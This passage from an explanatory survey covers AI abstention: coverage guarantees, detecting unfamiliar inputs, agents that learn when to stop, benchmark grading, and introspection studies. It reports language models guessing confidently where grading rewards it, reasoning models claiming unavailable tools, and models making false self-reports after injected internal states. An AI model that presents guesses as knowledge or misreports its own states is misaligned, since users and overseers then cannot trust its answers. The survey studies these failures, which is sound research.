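Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's ranges might achieve the promised hit rate on average and still be wrong for every patient under 25. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are under 25 and all their ranges are wrong, while 900 of the other 950 patients get a correct one. The overall hit rate is still 90%.

Each patient would prefer a 90% guarantee for people with exactly their own age, history and symptoms, which statisticians call *conditional coverage*. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of data. If measurements such as weight vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient. No past patient matches the new one exactly, so without further assumptions, the data can't rule out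 an abrupt change in the response to the drug at that combination of measurements.

Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, a 90% hit rate within every group that contains at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to use ranges with an overall hit rate of 99%. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, at most a tenth of its members would get a wrong range. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method does better if the groups can be chosen in any way. If the model's errors follow the same bell curve for everyone, the ranges must be about 57% longer than ordinary 90% ranges, or twice as long to protect groups of 1%.

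Designers can do better by choosing groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, and calibrating the ranges separately for each group. The system can identify each patient's group and how much data it has for that group. A group with fewer than nine patients in the calibration data gets an infinitely long range at the 90% level, so very fine divisions are useless without a lot of data.

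When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues give each patient the longest range that any of the patient's groups requires. Whether this is practical depends on the *VC dimension* of the collection of groups, which is the largest number of points that the collection can divide in every possible way. If this dimension is small compared with the number of past patients in the smallest protected group, the ranges need not be much longer than necessary. If it exceeds about twice the total number of past patients, even the best method is no better than the crude method.

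Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, recover another kind of guarantee by limiting how unevenly errors can be spread across patients. They consider the error rate in the neighbourhood of each possible patient and control, for example, the root mean square of these rates, which gives high rates more weight than an ordinary average does. If the root mean square is at most 10%, at most a quarter of patients can be in neighbourhoods with an error rate of 20% or more, whereas an ordinary average of 10% would allow half. The guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the data distribution, but it does not identify which patients are in the neighbourhoods with high error rates.

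If similar patients respond similarly, the system can learn from near matches, and a guarantee for each individual becomes possible in the long run. A finite set of patients cannot confirm this assumption, because responses could always change abruptly between two of them.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All these guarantees can fail under distribution shift. One precaution is to detect unfamiliar inputs and abstain on them, even though the system might get some of them right. The detector has to learn from familiar inputs alone, because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar ones will look like.

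In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 results, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no detector can learn to tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs well for every possible combination of the two. If the same input can come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source, the best decision depends on how often each source produces it, and the training data contain no information about the unfamiliar source. The impossibility also holds if the detector only has to rank inputs by how familiar they are.

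Detecting unfamiliar inputs can remain impossible even if they never overlap with familiar ones. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors with a finite VC dimension, which include most ordinary neural networks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended the result to all detectors, even those with no fixed limit on how many examples they can collect before deciding. Inputs that lie between the training examples might be unfamiliar, or they might be familiar ones that have not yet come up, and any finite set of examples is compatible with both.

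Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. If every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by more than some known distance, the detector can accept inputs within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. This is the agreement method again, since the detector accepts an input only if it is familiar in every situation compatible with the examples. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without such a gap if the probability of either kind of input changes smoothly from point to point. If the familiar inputs also all lie within a region of limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

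Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data often have such convenient properties. The system cannot verify the most important property, the gap between the two kinds of input, because that gap concerns inputs missing from the training data. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

### Using the new inputs before answering

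A system has more information for deciding when to abstain if it sees a batch of new inputs before it answers, even without the correct answers, because the batch may look suspicious when each input looks normal. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system that learned to classify lung scans before 2019. Any one scan showing COVID-19 might seem ordinary, but a sudden cluster of similar scans would stand out. Seeing the batch also helps against an adversary who finds one input that the system gets wrong and submits it repeatedly.

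Seeing users' questions as a batch can solve the problem of the machine part that fails within an unknown band of temperatures. Suppose the part has worked in every test, and users now ask about a batch of new temperatures. The tested temperatures divide the range into gaps, and the band must lie entirely within one of them. The system abstains on every gap that contains more than, say, five of the users' temperatures, and answers "works" for the rest. It makes no errors if the band lies in a gap where it abstains, and at most five if the band lies in any other gap. Because it accepts these few errors, the system no longer has to abstain everywhere.

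Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other kinds of rules. It trains a classifier in the usual way. It then looks for another rule that agrees with the classifier on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs, and abstains wherever the two differ. It repeats this until it finds no more such rules. With enough examples, the system makes few errors on the new inputs and rarely abstains on inputs like those in training, whatever the distribution shift. In an experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture that included capitals. A simple variant of the algorithm was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and most of those it abstained on were capitals.

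The guarantee cannot limit abstentions on the new inputs, because all of them might be unlike anything in training. It also assumes that the same rule determines the right answers before and after the shift, and that this rule is among the candidates. Without the right answers, the system can detect a change in the inputs but not in the rule. For example, if a new law changes which images are illegal, the images may look the same as before.

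Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method as a substitute for representative data. If a system trained mostly on light-skinned faces abstains mainly on dark-skinned ones, it avoids errors by denying dark-skinned people the service.

Kalai and Kanade assign each abstention a fixed loss, smaller than that of an error. Their system chooses when to abstain on a new batch of inputs by minimising its worst-case loss over all the rules that fit the training examples. Suppose an abstention counts as a tenth of an error, and 10% of the new inputs are of kinds missing from the training data. The expected loss is then at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 errors per input, plus a term that shrinks as the numbers of training examples and new inputs grow. For rules with a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 of each, that term is about 0.004.

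The system does not need to know which inputs are missing from the training data. It can calculate its worst-case loss on the batch from the information it already has, but the calculation is valid only if one of the candidate rules is true.

### Rejecting a whole data set

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), the learner compares labelled training examples with unlabelled new inputs, then accepts or rejects the new data as a whole. If it accepts, it produces a classifier that very probably has a low error rate on the new data. The learner must also very probably accept if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, so it cannot simply reject everything (*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, 2024). A hospital could run such a test on its own scans before using a system trained elsewhere.

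The learner tests whether the shift in the inputs matters, so nobody has to assume that the shift is small. But because the new inputs again come without labels, the guaranteed error rate depends on how well a single rule can fit both the old and the new data, which the learner cannot measure.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that deciding whether to reject a whole data set is equivalent to deciding which individual inputs to reject, if the learner has to succeed for every possible distribution of training inputs. The two tasks may differ in difficulty for particular distributions. For example, for rules computed by shallow circuits of logic gates, with all training inputs equally likely, there is an efficient method for judging the whole data set, but the paper reports no known efficient method for selecting individual inputs.

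A learner may also be unable to measure how well it abstains. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) studies a setting where an adversary inserts inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. The learner is penalized for errors and for abstaining on ordinary inputs, but not for abstaining on inserted ones. It sees the right answer after every input but never finds out which inputs were inserted. It can therefore count its errors but not its unnecessary abstentions, even though both have provable limits.

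### Agents that learn when to stop

In a long task, one bad action can lead an agent into situations that its training never covered. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends abstention with unlabelled inputs to agents that imitate an expert. The agent receives complete records of the expert's actions in one environment, but only the situations the expert passed through in another. For a self-driving car, these could be full recordings from one city and dashcam videos without the steering commands from another.

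The agent has to learn a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a rule for when to stop. It must rarely stop in the first environment. In the second, it must do nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

Goel and colleagues' algorithm starts from one policy that fits all the recorded actions and chooses a small set of other policies, called *validators*, that also fit them. The agent follows the first policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement.

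A few validators are enough, however long the task is. Suppose someone draws 20 policies at random from the same pool. By symmetry, the chance that a particular policy disagrees with the agent's before any of the other 19 does is at most 1 in 20. The other 19 would therefore stop the agent in time on at least 95% of routes, on average. A theorem from game theory extends this to a way of choosing validators that works equally well against every policy in the pool, including the expert's, even though the algorithm does not know which policy is the expert's.

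Treating each step as a separate question would require much more data. In Goel and colleagues' analysis, the amount needed would grow with the square of the number of steps, so a 100-step task could require 10,000 times as much. If the expert acts partly at random, the policies may differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. In that case, the agent adds up the differences and stops when the total becomes too large. This takes more data. Halving the permitted error multiplies the minimum number of recorded demonstrations by eight instead of four.

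Stopping is not always safe. The basic guarantee counts only the costs that arise before the agent stops, so a car that halted in the middle of a motorway could still satisfy it. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a car that hands control to the expert when it stops. This analysis counts costs over the whole journey, including any that result from the car's position at the handover. It assumes that the expert can take over at once.

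Both versions assume that the expert follows the same policy in the two environments and that this policy is among the candidates. Goel and colleagues show that the guarantees weaken only gradually if these assumptions are slightly wrong. The agent can check whether a candidate fits the recorded actions, but it has no record of what the expert did in the second environment. Suppose it learns to dose a drug at one hospital and then works at another that stocks the drug at twice the strength. If the patients look the same and every validator recommends the same number of millilitres, the agent would give double doses without stopping.

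## Whether training rewards admitting ignorance

A language model abstains only if its training makes "I don't know" a likely output. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. In later stages, called *post-training*, they reward the kinds of answers they want. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first stage produces confident errors even if the text is free of errors, and that the usual way of grading models makes those errors persist.

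### Producing valid text and judging it

A model that assigns probabilities to texts can also judge whether a text is valid, by accepting it if its probability is high enough. Kalai and colleagues use this to prove that producing valid text is at least as hard as judging validity.

Take a finite set of plausible texts, of which |V| are valid and |E| are errors, and suppose that the training text comes only from the valid ones. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the judge's test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in natural text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Then

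model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The fraction |V|/|E| is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the texts above the threshold and those texts' share of natural text.

1. The judge wrongly accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.
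2. The judge wrongly rejects valid texts that fall below the threshold. If these make up a share b of natural text, they make up b/2 of the test.
3. Apart from the gap δ, the model also gives a total probability of b to texts below the threshold. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since each has at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

Suppose the data don't include a woman's birthday, and a base model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, so it is wrong 364 times out of 365. Every date falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half of its test wrong. Here δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly the model's real error rate.

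Training tends to make δ small because, if δ were not zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some common factor would improve the model's predictions. Kalai and colleagues therefore call a small δ a weak form of calibration. This kind of calibration concerns how well the model imitates the frequencies of text, not whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### Facts that appear once

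If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If one example is removed at random from the data, the chance that no copy of it remains is the share of examples that occur only once. That share therefore estimates how often a new question will concern a fact missing from the data, which the model can only guess.

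The exact theorem subtracts small corrections, which lower the 20% to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples. The theorem covers only facts that follow no pattern. Country capitals appear many times, so the bound for them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, so the bound does not explain why models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store lists of books and articles.

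The result generalises a bound from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), which covered neither prompts nor abstention. Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala deny that hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce it, though it makes the model less calibrated. The 2025 paper describes a system with a database and a calculator that answers what it can look up or compute and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This system never errs, so by the theorem its δ must be large. It predicts text badly because it gives no birthday where natural text would give one. A program that must answer every question in an undecidable set can't avoid errors by abstaining.

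Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not teach a base model to abstain on facts missing from its own data. The model would imitate people, who write "I don't know" when they themselves lack the answer.

### How grading rewards guesses

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores less than an abstention, and even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave some, but under its instructions an admission could rank below an answer with factual errors.

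They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini under the usual grading, which counts only accuracy. When the models were told that only right answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower score under the usual grading therefore reflected its caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

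Exams for people sometimes deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). A system that is right with probability p expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is the utility U defined earlier, divided by 1 − τ, with t in place of τ. As before, answering pays only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. At a confidence of 0.6, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the system should abstain. At 0.8 it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

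Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If the penalty is hidden, models can't adapt to it, so a model that guesses freely does better when the penalty is small and a cautious one does better when it is large. In February 2026 they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. With no stated penalty, the safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy, for Gemini from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, for Gemini from 0.46 to 0.55.

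The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard and would have scored higher by never answering. A penalty gives a model a reason to use information about its own reliability, but does not provide that information.

### Reinforcement learning and abstention

Grading does more harm if it is also used for training. Many developers now use reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics, and reward only correct final answers, so "I don't know" gets no more reward than a wrong answer.

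*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. The paper compares two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained on such questions 24% less often on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science. Letting one of them reason at greater length improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse.

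This comparison is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. A more direct test used Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example answers and then from preferences between answers, but it fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. On questions with missing context, however, the sharp drop came in the first stage, so outcome rewards are not the only cause. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example answers included too few such questions.

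Two results from 2026 suggest that reasoning training makes models less likely to admit what they cannot do. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call software tools that were not available, although the training involved no tools. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models abstained less than their ordinary versions, and also attributed the difference to reasoning training. The reasoning models spent at least as long reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

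Models often show some sign that they should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found chains of thought that expressed doubt but ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to act on it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured whether ten small models leaned towards answering or abstaining before they produced their first word. This measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small classifier trained on a few of the models' internal components made the correct decision 12.2 percentage points more often. At least part of the failure therefore lies in the decision to answer, which training can change.

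The evidence supports the claim that outcome-only rewards discourage abstention, but it does not establish how strongly they do so in current models, since the models tested in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning training also does not necessarily eliminate abstention. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both reasoning models, yet one declined to answer about 24 times as often as the other.

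### Whether developers have changed the scoring

Only some evaluations and training methods distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* reports that four of the best-known benchmarks still give no credit for declining to answer. Anthropic, by contrast, used a net score of right answers minus wrong ones in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. Jackson and colleagues built an index with the same penalty in 2025, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. Other researchers have trained models with separate rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors.

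The best evidence that changing the scoring works concerns instructions and the choice between methods. In the *Nature* experiment, stating the penalties made models abstain more. Kirichenko and colleagues got a similar improvement from a general instruction describing when to abstain, with few additional needless abstentions. Neither experiment retrained a model. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* reports that rewarding efficient reasoning during training improved abstention, but the models had only about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

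### Chance and ignorance

Penalties can make it worthwhile to act on low confidence, but confidence can be low either because the outcome is random or because the system lacks information. Suppose a learner knows that one coin is fair and that another has the same face on both sides, but doesn't know which face. It gives heads a probability of 50% on the next toss of either coin. Nobody could do better with the fair coin, but anyone who had seen the second coin could predict its every toss. A system deciding whether to defer must distinguish these cases, because an expert can help only in the second.

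A loss is *proper* if a learner minimises its expected loss by reporting the probability it actually holds, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper for ordinary forecasts. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss could be strictly proper for second-order reports, which assign probabilities to the possible values of the chance itself. If a coin is known to be fair, the honest second-order report for heads is "certainly 50%". If it is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed, the honest report is "0% or 100%, equally likely".

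No loss that depends on a single toss can draw out both reports. If the learner reports R, its expected loss with either coin is

0.5 × L(R, heads) + 0.5 × L(R, tails).

The formula is the same for both coins, so any report that is best for one is also best for the other. The learner therefore has no reason to prefer the honest report in both cases.

Bengs and colleagues went further in their formal theorem, as stated in January 2023, claiming that under certain conditions no loss is even proper in the weaker sense, where honesty may tie with other reports. This claim is too strong. Averaging the possible chances in the report and applying the Brier score to the average gives a loss that meets one set of their conditions for yes-or-no outcomes, and an honest report minimises it. Every other report with the same average also minimises it, however, so this loss gives the learner no incentive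 to reveal its ignorance. Their main conclusion, that no strictly proper loss of this kind seems to exist, still stands.

Researchers had already proposed losses that penalize overly definite reports. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) points out that the amount of ignorance the learner then expresses depends largely on how large the designer makes the penalty. Bengs and colleagues conclude that a learner needs a prior to learn to represent its own ignorance, and that this prior influences how much ignorance it represents.

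Two outcomes from the same case provide a way round the problem. If someone tosses each coin twice, the learner should make different predictions:

| Result of two tosses | Fair coin | Coin with two like faces |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
| Two tails | 25% | 50% |

An ordinary strictly proper loss applied to the pair now rewards the learner for reporting these different probabilities. The probability of two heads minus the square of the probability of heads is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the other. This difference is the variance of the learner's belief about the probability of heads, so it measures the learner's ignorance, not the randomness of the flips. The impossibility argument does not apply because it covers only losses that depend on a single outcome.

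In 2024, Daniel Johnson, Daniel Tarlow, David Duvenaud and Chris Maddison proposed training models to predict pairs of independent answers to the same question. Seeing the first answer helps a model predict the second only if it did not already know how likely each answer was. Work on *higher-order calibration* extends the idea to more than two answers per question, because two reveal only the average and variance of the model's belief and more answers reveal more of its shape.

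The method needs independent repetitions of the same case. Two doctors can diagnose the same patient separately, but if both learned the same mistake, their agreement will make chance look like ignorance. Tomorrow's weather happens only once, so there is no second outcome to compare. Pairs are unnecessary for a question with one fixed answer, such as a person's birthday, because a second correct answer would always match the first. All of the model's uncertainty is then ignorance, which an ordinary probability already measures.

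## Whether models have inside information about their own correctness

Rewarding a model for abstaining at the right time helps only if the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong. It might do this by introspection. People seem to know things about their own minds that nobody else can observe, and a language model might similarly detect that it is guessing when an observer could not. But psychologists have found that people know less about themselves through introspection than they think.

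In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories instead of observing its real causes. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position. Asher Koriat argued in 1997 that people predict how well they will remember something by relying on cues, such as how familiar the material feels, rather than by inspecting the memory itself.

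Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed in 1999 that people who lack a skill may also be unable to see their mistakes. Someone who does not know a rule of grammar, for example, cannot use it to check a sentence. The lowest-scoring quarter of their participants scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Critics object that statistics alone could produce this pattern. If everyone had equally little insight into their own skill and put themselves at the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter would still overestimate themselves by about 48 points on average, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 28.

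### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in language models. The first is *privileged access*, which means that a model's report about itself must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The second is that the report must come from a representation, such as "my answer was a guess", that is about another of the model's representations.

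Singh and colleagues explain the condition about representations by comparing it to *reflection* in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every language model uses its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. It is less clear whether any model also represents them as states of its own. Accurate reports cannot settle this, because a simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers grew too large, and it might usually be right without monitoring anything as a state of its own. Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for this condition.

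Other researchers define introspection less strictly. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan count any accurate report as introspection if the state it describes helped to cause the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that under this definition, a patient who reads a thermometer to find out whether he has a fever would be introspecting. They require a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

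In one study, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words, was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it.

Privileged access matters more than the condition about representations for finding the edge of competence. A warning signal that appeared only before wrong answers would be useful even if it worked like the simple rule about large numbers. But if an outsider could predict the errors equally well from the question, nobody would need to rely on the system's own judgement.

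### Predicting correctness from hidden states

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for privileged access without asking models to report anything. They gave factual questions and mathematics problems to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and recorded each model's hidden states at the end of the question, before it answered. They then trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict whether the model would answer correctly from these states. They trained other probes to predict the same model's success from the hidden states of a different model that had read the same question. If a model has inside information about its own correctness, the probe trained on that model's states should be more accurate.

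Across all questions, a model's own internal states did not consistently predict its success better than other models' states did. Gemma was the only exception, but its states were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so they probably just contain more information about the questions.

This comparison could hide inside information, because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Signs that one model will succeed therefore usually predict that the other will too. To address this, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with a model's own states than with the best other model's, averaged over layers. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions, and MATH is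 a set of mathematics problems. The results include Qwen-3-32B, a larger model they added as a check.

| Model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

For each of the three smaller models, its own states predicted its success better than another model's states did on factual questions where the models disagreed. This held for all three sets of factual questions. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a stored fact. There was no such advantage in mathematics, and on one set of school problems, another model's states usually gave better predictions.

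The advantage for facts is small. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5% of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. Gemma's gain of 0.034 on TriviaQA closed 6.8% of that distance, which implies that the AUROC rose from about 0.50, no better than chance, to about 0.53. Correctness on these questions is hard to predict by design, since a question's general difficulty does not indicate which of two models will fail on it.

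The comparison may even exaggerate how much inside information a model has. If the other model's states contain signs of that model's own success, the outside probe will have learned to treat them as signs that both models will succeed. On these questions, such signs mislead the outside probe and lower its score.

Much of what the probes detect seems to be familiarity with the topic. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual questions and 76% on MATH. On the school problems, the probes fell to chance, because words such as "savings account" don't indicate how hard the calculation is. So the probes rely partly on the same kind of cue as Koriat's learners.

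These results concern forecasts made before the model answers. A finished solution may still help the model judge whether its answer is correct, as it seems to have helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Kale's mathematics problems. But the solution could also help an outside reader, so this is not evidence of privileged access.

A probe that predicts correctness may also be detecting the model's own judgement of its answer, and a probe that follows that judgement will miss the model's confident errors. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) points out that the model's judgement and actual correctness usually agree, so an ordinary test cannot separate them. Lu looked at cases in which a model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Probes trained in the usual way often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. In four models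 with up to 14 billion parameters, the signal for the model's judgement carried over between mathematics and factual recall, but the signal for actual correctness did not.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from models that learn to predict their own behavior. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict, for example, whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even, or what the second character of their reply would be. The models had to answer without writing out the reply first.

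Binder and colleagues trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to predict its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match, without new training in self-prediction. But training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself only from 33% to 49%, and models failed to predict long outputs such as stories.

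Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate itself, working out internally what it would answer and then determining the relevant property of that answer. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access but do not accept that it requires any representation of the model's own states. Self-simulation would also be of little use for judging correctness, because a model that works out that it would answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia has not learned that the answer is wrong.

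Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection. A model may predict itself well only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so a fair test must compare it with a nearly identical one. They compared 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random starting point of their training. In one experiment, they measured the probabilities a model gave to two versions of a sentence, and separately asked it about their grammar. If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. They found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting the next word of a text.

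The two results are compatible, because Binder's team trained its models to predict themselves and Song's did not. Training might create an ability that models otherwise lack, but it does not always. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to judge claims about their own behaviour and each other's. The two models were equally good at judging claims about either one.

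Some apparent successes disappear under stricter controls. In 2025 Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences with labels computed from its own hidden states, and it learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a classifier given only the input predicted some of these labels at least as well as the model did. When they broke the connection between other labels and the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label.

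Singh and colleagues regard an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to choose between products such as condos and refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. The team randomly set the weight each person gave to each feature, and the training examples never stated these weights. When the researchers later asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices revealed. A model without this training could not guess the weights. However, the trained model may have been recalling stored facts about its preferences instead of observing its decisions as it made them.

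### Injected thoughts

A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and ask the model whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

1. He recorded a model's hidden states in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted their average for other words. The difference represents the concept of bread.
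2. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials.
3. He added the difference to the model's hidden states at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.
4. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

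At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It and the other released models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Sometimes it denied an injection that was plainly influencing it. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

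Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it chose "apple" three times out of four, regardless of the injected concept. Correct names also appeared later in its replies than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then make up the content. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves.

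Their controls also showed false reports. At one setting where Qwen was good at detecting injections, the injections led it to claim in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either claim, so the injections did more than make it agreeable, but a single "yes" is weak evidence that it detected an injection.

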